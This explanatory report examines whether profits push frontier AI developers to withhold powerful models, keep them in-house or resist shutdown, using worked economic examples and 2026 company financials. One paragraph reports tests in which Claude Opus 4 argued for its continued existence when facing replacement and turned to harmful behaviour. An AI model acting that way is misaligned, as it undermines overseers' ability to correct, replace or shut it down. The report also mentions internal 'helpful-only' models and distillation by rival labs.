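# Do profits push AI developers to keep powerful systems secret and to resist shutting them down?

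## What counts as secrecy and as resistance to shutdown?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They sell the use of these systems to businesses and the public, but mostly keep the systems themselves on computers they control. One system can serve a very large number of customers at once, so a strong one may bring in a great deal of money. Some writers have argued that this money gives developers a reason to hide their best systems and to keep them running when they should be shut down. Judging this argument requires careful definitions of "hide" and "shut down", because an AI system is a file that can run in thousands of places at the same time, and there are many ways to do either.

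The core of the system is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train the model, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights are then a file, and anyone who has the file can run copies of the model.

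Copying the file that holds a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Economists call such goods non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classes software and knowledge of algorithms as non-rival in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). But each running copy occupies specialised chips and uses electricity, so hardware limits how many can work at once. According to an essay from the research group Epoch AI, the number of future AI workers can grow at least as fast as factories produce new hardware, because these workers are software.

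As a result, a developer pays a large sum once to train a model and a small sum each time the model is used. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an estimate that OpenAI spent $40 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and that answering a query costs a few cents. At three cents a query, $40 million would pay for about 1.3 billion answers.

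Leasing means selling the use of a model while keeping the weights. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, the model runs in a data centre, and only the answers are sent back. Customers pay a subscription or a metered price. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe this outside access as tiered, metered and logged, meaning that the developer decides who may use which model, measures the use and keeps a record of it. Leasing lets the developer collect rent and shut the model down. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up both, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Even with leasing, a rival can acquire some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation.

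A developer can also use a model for its own work. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper also distinguish it from development, counting a tool as deployed when it performs tasks and generates value inside the company, but not while it is still being built. Most of what follows concerns the choice between using a model inside the company and leasing the same model to everyone else.

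### Secrecy and withholding

Withholding a model means declining to offer it to outsiders, while secrecy means concealing something about it. The two often go together, but a company can withhold a model openly by announcing it and publishing its test results without offering outsiders access. A company can also be secretive about a model that anyone can pay to use, for example by refusing to explain how it trained the model.

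In Bostrom's account, a developer can be open to different degrees about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A post for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, uses two broader categories, technical information, such as code and data, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines. Because this report asks about profit, sorting secrets by what the owner stands to gain from keeping them is more useful, and it gives four kinds of information that an owner might conceal.

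The first thing a developer can keep secret is that a model exists. Kwon and Casper point out that user reports, outside researchers, the press and competitors all reveal information about a leased model, while a model used only internally produces no such signals. Regulators therefore cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Withholding a model makes this kind of secrecy easy, because a company with no customers for the model only has to say nothing about it.

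A developer may admit that a model exists but keep quiet about its abilities. This can happen even with a publicly available model, because the company may use a different version internally. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems launch training runs or change experimental code. Test results for the public version do not cover these internal systems. Developers can also profit from keeping quiet about abilities. Bostrom notes that whoever first knows that a market-moving technology has become feasible can trade on that knowledge, even if they are the only one to have the technology for just a short time.

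The most familiar kind of secrecy concerns methods. Much like makers of chemicals or soft drinks, AI companies treat their training recipes, choice of data and model designs as trade secrets. A rival who learned them could catch up at a fraction of the original cost.

Incidents include thefts, failed safety tests, and models getting past the limits set for them. A developer's motive for hiding them differs from its motive for hiding its methods. News of an incident seldom helps a competitor build anything, but it can drive away customers, and it gives regulators and courts something to act on. Evidence that a company guards its methods closely is therefore poor evidence that it would hide an incident.

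Companies can also withhold information while disclosing that they are doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, provides for published risk reports. The company may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or for legal reasons, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. It also commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The public could therefore learn about a model that is never sold. The rule's weakness is that the 30 days begin only when the company itself determines that a model could pose such risks.

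None of these acts is enough to show a developer's motive. A developer may withhold a model because it is dangerous or unfinished, because there are too few chips to serve it, or because it is worth more in-house. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, which fits several of these explanations equally well.

### Degrees of stopping

A shutdown is the ending of a model's use, in part or entirely, for a time or for good, and halting a model's training counts as one too. The forms differ a good deal in what they cost the owner:

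- Delaying a release. The model exists and staff may go on using it. Customers lose nothing they already had, and the developer forgoes new income.
- Restricting customers. The developer blocks some kinds of request, or closes the model to some groups of users, and goes on serving the rest.
- Returning to an older version. The developer takes the model off the market and puts a weaker predecessor in its place, so customers still have a service to pay for.
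- Ending internal use. The company's own researchers and automated processes stop working with the model. This slows research and leaves sales alone, at least at first.
- Halting training. The model stays unfinished, and the developer's rivals gain time.
- Deleting the weights. This is the only step that the owner cannot undo, short of paying for the training again.

Several of these steps appear in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025. If a model needed stricter safeguards than the company could immediately provide, the company would begin with interim measures, such as blocking responses or switching to a less capable model for a particular subject. If those could not control the risk, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and if the problem was protecting the weights from theft, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any model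 of comparable or greater ability until its security was good enough. A footnote adds that, among measures meeting the safety criteria, the company would choose those that "minimize changes to customer experience", so the policy openly allowed commercial interests to influence the choice.

An owner may resist one of these steps and accept another. Anthropic readily stops leasing old models but declines to delete them. It retires models regularly because, it says, the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. Yet its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published six months after the policy that provided for deletion, promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 from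 general use under that promise on 5 January 2026. Profit does not obviously explain the refusal to delete. The company cites users attached to particular models, the value of old models for research, safety, and the possibility that models have interests of their own, and it calls preservation a low-cost step. Keeping the weights is still a risk if a model ever proves seriously dangerous, since someone could steal them or restart the model.

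Retirements of this sort are weak evidence about whether owners resist shutdown, because an owner loses little income by replacing an outdated product with a better one. Stronger evidence comes from models that still earn money, or soon would, and that the owner has some reason to stop, such as a failed test, an accident or a regulator's request. The owner can resist by carrying on anyway, delaying the decision, lobbying against a law that would require a halt, or weakening an earlier promise.

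A developer can also attach conditions to its acceptance. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would do so only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and only while it believed that its lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival) was significant. Anthropic makes a further commitment that applies if competitors have strong safeguards, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But it declines to commit unilaterally to following the safety measures it recommends to the whole industry.

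Whether a developer resists depends largely on the step in question. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the Associated Press reported a training delay of six weeks or more. Both steps set back a company in a race, but they concern models that were not yet on general sale. A developer that accepts them might still balk at withdrawing a product that customers pay for every day.

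In AI research, "resistance to shutdown" can also describe models that act to avoid being switched off. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left no other option. That is a problem with what a model learns in training, whereas the claim about profits concerns the people who own the model and decide whether it runs. The claim could be true even of a system with no tendency to protect itself.

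### The claim and where it comes from

The first part of the claim is that profit gives a model's owner a reason for secrecy, and in some circumstances for withholding the model altogether. The argument starts from the excess return, which is profit above what the owner needs to cover costs and the normal return on capital. If every developer had an equally good model, competition would push the price of using one down towards the cost of chips and power, and the excess return would disappear. Large returns therefore depend on having a model that rivals can't match. Anything that helps rivals catch up reduces those returns, including a published method, a hint of what has become possible, or outputs to train on.

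Profit can also discourage a developer from shutting a model down. By the time the model is ready, the developer has already paid to train it, and each day of leasing it out may bring in much more than it costs to run the chips. The developer loses that difference every day the model is off. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its owner (an externality, in economic terms), so the owner weighs all of the lost income against only part of the damage.

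The economic premise predates the companies. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined workers made by scanning a human brain and running the result as software. Copies of such a worker would need no upbringing or schooling. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, expected their labour to sell for well above the cost of running another copy, to recoup the initial training. He expected some groups of copies to centralise decisions about further copying in order to control the price. He also foresaw piracy and, with it, some paranoia about security. Gizmodo later quoted his summary: train one good lawyer, then make a billion. Shulman (2010), in an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, also assumed cheap copying but asked how it would affect the way copies behave towards one another. These two works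 are sources for the economics of copying, not for the claim about secrecy and shutdown.

Bostrom came closer to the first part, about secrecy. He described the standard economic view that firms invest in new ideas because patents or trade secrecy let them earn monopoly profits. He also gave reasons to doubt that secrecy is always profitable. Imitation takes time, so an inventor who publishes may still have a short monopoly. A firm can profit from giving away an idea if the idea makes something else it owns more valuable. Able researchers like to publish, so a company that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. When he wrote, the leading AI developers published a great deal.

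AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), whose primary author is Katja Grace, illustrates resistance to shutdown with a person who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off. This person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is the dangerous one, and values the future of humanity highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career (1 per cent of ten), and they would lose more by calling off the project, so they deploy. If they also think that somebody else would deploy a similar model anyway, they have even less reason to hold back. The example doesn't require malice, or even much greed, but it does assume that one person makes the decision and bears the loss from stopping, which laws and ownership rules can change.

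In the fullest recent version of the secrecy argument, Stix and colleagues argue that developers may come to earn more by using their best systems themselves than by selling access to them. This puts the claim's two parts, secrecy and resistance to shutdown, in some tension. A developer that sells public access to a model would lose a great deal of daily income by switching it off, but it can hardly keep the model's existence secret. One that keeps the model in-house can hide it easily and has no subscriptions to lose, though shutting it down would still mean losing the work the model does for the company.

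## How much can a copyable, leased AI system earn?

A developer that leases out a model earns the difference between what customers pay for an hour of its work and what that hour costs to run, multiplied by the number of hours it sells. From these earnings it has to recover the cost of training. As a formula:

yearly profit before training = copies × hours × (price − running cost)

"Copies" means the number of instances of the model working at once, "hours" is how long each works in a year, and the running cost covers chips and electricity.

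Suppose a developer runs one million copies all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the copies work 8.76 billion hours, about as many as 4.4 million people in full-time jobs of 2,000 hours a year. If the work sells for $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, the developer keeps $45 an hour, or about $394 billion over the year. At that rate, it would recover a training cost of $20 billion in under three weeks. These numbers are invented, but they make it easier to see which quantities matter most.

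Now suppose a rival trains an equally good model. Customers go to whichever is cheaper, and each developer gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $5. If the price settles at $8, the developer keeps $3 an hour, or about $26 billion a year, and needs about nine months to recover the $20 billion. The price has then fallen by 84 per cent and the profit by 93 per cent, because the running cost has not changed. If the price fell to $5, the developer would never recover the cost of training.

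A partial lead gives a result in between. If the rival's model costs $8 an hour but takes twice as long to do the same job, customers will pay up to $16 an hour for the faster one.

| Price per hour | Situation | Yearly profit before training | Time to recover $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | No rival model can do the work | $394 billion | Under three weeks |
| $16 | Rival's model is half as fast | $96 billion | Two and a half months |
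| $8 | Rival's model is equally good | $26 billion | About nine months |
| $5 | Competition removes the whole margin | Nothing | Never |

Copying is equally cheap in every row of the table, so copying alone does not make an owner rich. The large returns come from being the only one who can sell the product. The gap between the $50 and $8 rows is about $368 billion a year, or roughly $1 billion a day. If a developer in this position could delay its rival by a month by keeping its methods secret, it would gain about $31 billion, more than the model cost to train.

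The illustration assumes that customers will buy every hour the copies can work, which favors the owner because rented chips cost money even when idle. To cover its running costs, the developer has to sell a tenth of the hours at $50 an hour, or five-eighths of them at $8.

### Copying and the price of work

The illustration also assumes that the price stays fixed however many copies there are. Hanson's 1994 essay on copied workers explains why the price would fall. If anyone who controls a copy is free to make more, they will do so whenever another copy can earn more than it costs to run. Each new copy adds to the supply of that kind of labour and lowers its price, until the price is close to the running cost.

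Suppose, in the same example, that a second million copies would lower the price from $50 to $25 an hour. An owner who controlled all the copies would not add the second million, because two million copies earning $20 an hour above cost make $350 billion a year, less than the $394 billion that one million made. A separate owner would add them, because its million copies would earn $175 billion a year and the lower price would mostly reduce someone else's income. A third owner may then find it profitable to enter at the lower price. Only a group that controls the number of copies can prevent this, which is why Hanson expected some groups to centralise decisions about copying.

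An exclusive owner therefore has a reason to limit how much of a model's labour it sells, as well as a reason to keep rivals out. At present, though, much of the limit on sales comes from the supply of chips. In the illustration, a developer would need fifteen times as many copies to earn as much at $8 as it did at $50, and it could not quickly get the chips to run them.

Scarce chips slow the fall in price that Hanson described, but the model's owner doesn't necessarily gain, because developers that rent their hardware bid against each other for it, which lets suppliers charge more. If the running cost rose from $5 to $7 an hour while the model's work sold for $8, the developer would be left with about $9 billion a year and would need more than two years to recover its $20 billion. If exclusivity let it charge $50 an hour, the same increase would take less than a twentieth of its profit,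 so exclusivity protects an owner from higher supplier charges as well as from competition.

### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Until late 2026, outsiders knew the finances of the leading developers mainly from leaks. Then, on 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The first version left out the third quarter, which ended in September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the numbers then in circulation for that quarter, revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November replaced them. Revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The adjusted margin was 15 per cent, down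 from 19 per cent in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

An operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, including research. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and, in Anthropic's case, $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Counting those costs, the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the notes' rising value as a cost, although no money left the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion of it in mid-2026.

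Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collected press reports of OpenAI's third-quarter results, which came out through investors. According to those reports, revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

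| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the real gap between their revenues is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so counting revenue differently would not turn its loss into a profit.

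Neither company is close to the $50 row of the first table. Anthropic had the better result of the two, and four quarters like its third would bring an adjusted operating profit of about $10 billion. If a copyable worker could bring such large returns, something is preventing these companies from earning most of them.

### Where the money goes

The largest cost is computing power. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a short item on a Chinese business news site, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at about $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. In Rijo's account, the amended filing gives no price for the same capacity on a long contract. If Anthropic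 had bought it for half as much, its adjusted margin would have been about 29 per cent instead of 15. On that assumption, the suppliers of scarce chips earned as much from the shortage as Anthropic made in adjusted profit.

Price competition has reduced earnings by a smaller but visible amount. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. If customers had bought just as much without those reductions, the adjusted margin would have been about 17 per cent, but they might have bought less. OpenAI's recovery in the same quarter was partly due to what Bloomberg, in Dina's summary, called aggressive price cuts.

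These cuts do not always cost a developer money. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026), a reading of the company's first prospectus, quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost per task falls by 25 to 45 per cent with each release. To keep its revenue level, a seller needs to sell a third more work after a 25 per cent cut and about 80 per cent more after a 45 per cent cut. Anthropic's sales volume has so far grown by much more than that. After it cut the price of its best model in November 2025, its quarterly growth rose from 48 per cent to 132 per cent. The new model was also better, so the lower price can't explain all of the rise. Still, a developer with spare capacity may earn more by selling widely at a moderate price than by holding out for $50 an hour. As Armstrong points out, it then has to keep volume growing faster than prices fall, while bound by computing contracts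 it signed years in advance.

The illustration's least realistic assumption is that the owner pays for training only once. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months to the end of September brought in more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Armstrong compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio is only as good as its next film. The 80 per cent figure overstates how fast a model loses its value, because many customers simply switched to a newer Anthropic model. The company kept their money, but it had to train the newer model to do so.

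In the illustration, the result changes completely if a model is replaced by a better one after six months. At $8 an hour, the model earns about $13 billion in that time, $7 billion less than it cost to train. At $50 an hour, it earns $197 billion. A developer that trained a new $20 billion model twice a year would lose nearly $14 billion a year if its rivals were equally good, and make more than $350 billion a year if it stayed ahead throughout. Under those conditions, no developer would choose to train a model that merely matched the competition unless it expected the next one to do better.

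This may explain another number in the prospectus, a margin of 85 per cent rather than 15, which Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That margin must exclude most of Anthropic's spending, since its total operating expenses in the second quarter were $10.6 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. If it measures what remains after the cost of answering customers' requests, each sale looks rather like the $50 row of the table, where the margin is 90 per cent. Anthropic would then be earning a great deal from its lead and spending nearly all of it to keep that lead.

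Developers can rationally spend more than they earn in such a race. A developer with a 50% chance of being the only seller for a year at $50 an hour has an expected return of $197 billion, and would be willing to spend most of that on the attempt. If several developers reason this way, their combined spending can equal the value of the whole prize before anyone wins it. OpenAI's losses are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with a business that will never be profitable, and a single quarter's accounts aren't enough to distinguish the two.

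### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised before in an initial public offering. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the price reached $114.99, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). In March, OpenAI's investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

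At the offer price, buyers paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and about 150 times its annualised adjusted operating profit. A price that high depends on much larger profits in later years. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculated that to justify a valuation of $2 trillion, the company would need revenue of $519 billion a year by 2031, more than double Meta's revenue in 2026. They assumed that shareholders want a return of 10 per cent a year until 2031, and that the company will then be worth 21.3 times its yearly earnings, like other large technology firms. They also assumed a pre-tax profit margin of 30 per cent and a tax rate of 21 per cent.

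If anything, that estimate is low. Compounding $2 trillion at 10 per cent for five full years gives about $3.2 trillion, and the other assumptions then imply revenue of about $640 billion. If we start from the offer price of $1.5 trillion instead, the earlier estimate falls to roughly $390 billion and this one to $480 billion, six or seven times Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter. At a 30 per cent margin, the company would make between $117 billion and $144 billion a year before tax.

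These profits fall between the $8 and $50 rows of the first table, much closer to $8, so investors at this price are not counting on a model that no rival can match. They could be expecting a moderate lead, or ordinary competition on a much larger scale, since five million copies earning $3 an hour would bring in about $131 billion before training costs. A high valuation is evidence that investors expect large profits, but only weak evidence that they expect those profits to come from exclusivity.

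The size of the possible market makes such bets easier to understand. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors it could in theory sell more than $30 trillion of services a year. The company reportedly reached this figure by adding up work that AI models could do, whereas software companies normally add up what customers spend on software. The figure is close to the yearly output of the American economy, and the investment analyst Fred Hickey called it nonsense. But the revenue needed to justify the offer price is less than 2 per cent of the estimate, so an investor can think the estimate wildly inflated and still buy the shares.

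According to the same article, Anthropic hopes to reach nearly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, a more modest target that is about three times its third-quarter rate. That would leave the company well short of the revenue that the offer price implies for 2031, unless sales roughly doubled the following year or the company kept considerably more than 30 per cent of them as profit.

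### How much of the gain goes to customers?

Sceptics about these profits argue that a technology can create enormous value while its makers keep very little of it, so they can accept everything that developers say about the usefulness of AI. In the illustration, customers were willing to pay $50 for an hour of work that a second seller then supplied at $8. They save $42 an hour, or $368 billion a year, while the developer makes $26 billion, so more than nine-tenths of the gain goes to customers.

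What customers pay now suggests that they may keep some of the value an AI system produces. The top 5 per cent of Anthropic's business users, who use its programming tool, spend about $1,500 a month, according to Armstrong. That would buy 30 hours of a person's time at $50 an hour. If the tool does more than 30 hours' worth of useful work a month for a programmer, the programmer or their employer gets the extra value. Users without the programming tool spend less than $75 a month, the price of an hour and a half of work at the same rate.

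Customers can also leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this with the company's long commitments to buy computing power, which also make a halt expensive. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, thought that specialised models built on cheap open-source systems could easily reduce Anthropic's market share. When a model's weights can be downloaded, any company with enough chips can sell the model's work, which is very close to the free copying that Hanson had in mind.

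The strongest figure on the other side is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' spending with what they spent a year earlier. At the end of September it was about 900 per cent, or nine times as much. The measure covers only certain business customers, not individual subscribers, and Anthropic's models were often the best available for programming during that period. It shows that customers stay and buy more while a developer is ahead, but it is little evidence of how loyal they would be to one that had fallen behind.

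The sceptics may well be right about who gets most of the gain, but this does not weaken the case that profit encourages secrecy. If competition leaves a developer with $26 billion out of a possible $394 billion, it has all the more to gain by escaping competition. A company that could count on a comfortable profit whatever its rivals did would have less reason to hide its methods. Evidence that rivals catch up just as quickly without seeing anyone's methods would weaken the case, because a developer would then gain little by hiding them.

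Anthropic's treatment of distillation suggests that it values its lead highly. The company disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue had come from customers who broke its usage rules, most of them AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. It cut them off in August and September 2026, shortly before offering its shares to the public, when slower growth was especially unwelcome. Based on third-quarter revenue, that share would be worth $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic had other reasons to act, since these customers were breaking its terms and using chips that it could offer to someone else. But they were also making its models less exclusive, and each of them could have cost Anthropic more in future sales than it brought in.

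## When does keeping a system in-house pay better than leasing it?

Anthropic cut off the customers who were copying its models and kept leasing to everyone else. A developer could go further and stop leasing its best model to anyone if it would earn more by using the model in-house.

Writers most often discuss using in-house systems for AI research. Researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive people a frontier developer employs. Stix and colleagues expect in-house use to become more profitable than leasing. They imagine a company with hundreds of researchers gaining the equivalent of tens of millions by running copies of a model. According to Kwon and Casper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

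A developer that leases out a model that speeds up research helps all its customers, including rivals. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, ask why a company would give competitors the tools that accelerate its own work. They expect the incentive to keep models in-house to grow as the models approach human ability at technical tasks. One of their examples is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that only Google's staff can use. This example is weak because Google trained the assistant on its private data, which it would have reason to keep from outsiders even if it had no rivals in AI.

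A developer can also use its model to compete with its own customers, for example by selling software instead of leasing the model to software companies. The case for keeping a model private is especially clear in financial trading, because an advantage loses value when others have it too. Suppose a model finds a pricing error in the stock market that is worth $100 million a year to the only firm that knows of it. If a second firm finds the error, competition between the two reduces their combined profit to $40 million, or $20 million each. The developer could charge these two firms at most $40 million in total, less than half of what it would make by trading alone. But it could also lease the model to just one of them for nearly $100 million, so the gain comes from exclusivity, and the developer doesn't need to do the trading itself.

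Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Twenty gave a clear view on whether developers would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected developers to keep such models in-house, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. The most common reason for expecting in-house use was protecting a competitive advantage, raised in 12 interviews, followed by limited computing power, raised in 10.

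These numbers probably overstate how common the expectation is. The team invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement", so the sample leans towards researchers who take the idea seriously. The interviews also took place before leasing revenue grew enormously in 2026, which increased the amount of money a developer would give up by keeping a system in-house.

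### What has to be true for withholding to pay

A model's weights can serve both uses at once. If a developer has enough chips, it can run some copies for its own researchers and others for customers, and neither group gets in the other's way. It therefore has to choose between using the model only in-house and doing both:

in-house only = value of own use

both = value of own use + leasing profit − leakage

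Leakage is what the developer loses when leasing helps its rivals, who may train their models on the outputs or use the leased model to speed up their research. The value of own use appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Withholding pays better only if leakage is greater than the leasing profit.

Suppose a developer could earn $30 billion a year from leasing a model and $20 billion from using it in-house, but leasing would cause $8 billion in leakage. Doing both would yield $42 billion, against $20 billion from in-house use alone. The developer would earn more by withholding the model if leakage exceeded the $30 billion from leasing. With leakage of $35 billion, for example, doing both would yield only $15 billion.

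Making in-house use more valuable doesn't by itself remove the reason to lease. If in-house use were worth $200 billion instead of $20 billion, using the system in-house and leasing it would yield $222 billion, still $22 billion more than in-house use alone. So even if leasing income is tiny compared with the value of in-house research, as Stix and colleagues expect, a developer would still want to collect it.

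Their argument works if leakage grows along with the value of own use. They suggest it might, because in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, whatever a rival gains from access comes at the leader's expense. In the example, leakage is $8 billion, or 40 per cent of the $20 billion that own use is worth. At that rate, leakage would reach $30 billion once own use was worth $75 billion. If own use were worth $200 billion, leakage would be $80 billion, and the developer would lose $50 billion a year by leasing.

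It is hard to say whether the proportion would stay that high. A rival that leases the model gets a capable research assistant, but not the developer's code, past experimental results or chips. The rival also has to pay, and the developer can refuse to serve it. But a small gain in research speed could matter a great deal if each generation of models helps build the next.

A developer that withholds its best model can still lease the previous one, so it doesn't lose the whole $30 billion. If the older model would still bring in $18 billion, leasing the best one adds only $12 billion, and withholding it pays if leakage would exceed that amount. The developer could also lease a cheaper model distilled from its best one. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this, because serving the original would cost too much and expose it to distillation by others.

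Leakage should include only losses that withholding the system would prevent. In three of the interviews, researchers doubted that a developer could keep its advantage by withholding its system, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries independently. If rivals cost a developer $35 billion a year, but it would lose $20 billion of that even if it withheld the system, the leakage is $15 billion and the developer in the original example should lease.

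### When there are not enough chips

Chips are scarce, though we have assumed so far that the developer has enough for everything it wants to do. Time that a chip spends on customers' requests is therefore unavailable for research. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 analysis, calls this opportunity cost the main cost that AI companies now have to weigh. The companies will run all their chips either way, so the relevant cost of serving a customer is the value of what the chips could do instead.

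Microsoft gave its new AI chips first to its own Copilot assistants, then to its research, and left the rest to customers of its cloud service, Azure. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the AI chips the company brought into use in the previous two quarters. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained that the company's own products have higher margins and keep customers longer.

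An owner in this position compares what a chip-hour earns in research with what it earns from leasing. The first hours of research are worth a great deal because they go to the most promising experiments, and later hours are worth less. Leasing also earns less per hour as it expands, because the first hours go to the customers who will pay the most. The owner does best by moving chips from one use to the other until the last hour earns the same in both, which usually means dividing the chips between them.

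The shortage also makes withholding easier to justify. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has only enough chips to either lease the system or use it in-house at full scale. If it splits the chips evenly, it earns $18 billion from leasing and $14 billion from its own use. Each is more than half of the full-scale amount because the developer drops the least valuable work first. The table compares its choices with and without the shortage.

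| Yearly result in $ billions | Plentiful chips, leakage 8 | Plentiful chips, leakage 35 | Scarce chips, leakage 8 | Scarce chips, leakage 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leasing only | 22 | −5 | 22 | 15 |
| Both | 42 | 15 | 24 | 17 |

When chips are scarce, splitting them between in-house use and leasing earns $32 billion before leakage, only $12 billion more than in-house use alone. The developer should stop leasing once losses from leakage exceed $12 billion, compared with $30 billion when chips are plentiful. Unlike in the earlier comparison, this threshold depends on the value of in-house use, because each customer takes up chips the developer could have used itself.

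Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide its computing power between developing models, internal use and serving customers, according to a May podcast interview with its finance chief, Krishna Rao (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026). In the transcript (Sozai, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*), Rao says the company won't go below a certain level of computing power for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve. He adds that if Anthropic stopped its staff from using its models, it could use the freed chips to serve "billions of dollars of revenue". The company is therefore already giving up a good deal of leasing income for in-house work, while continuing to lease.

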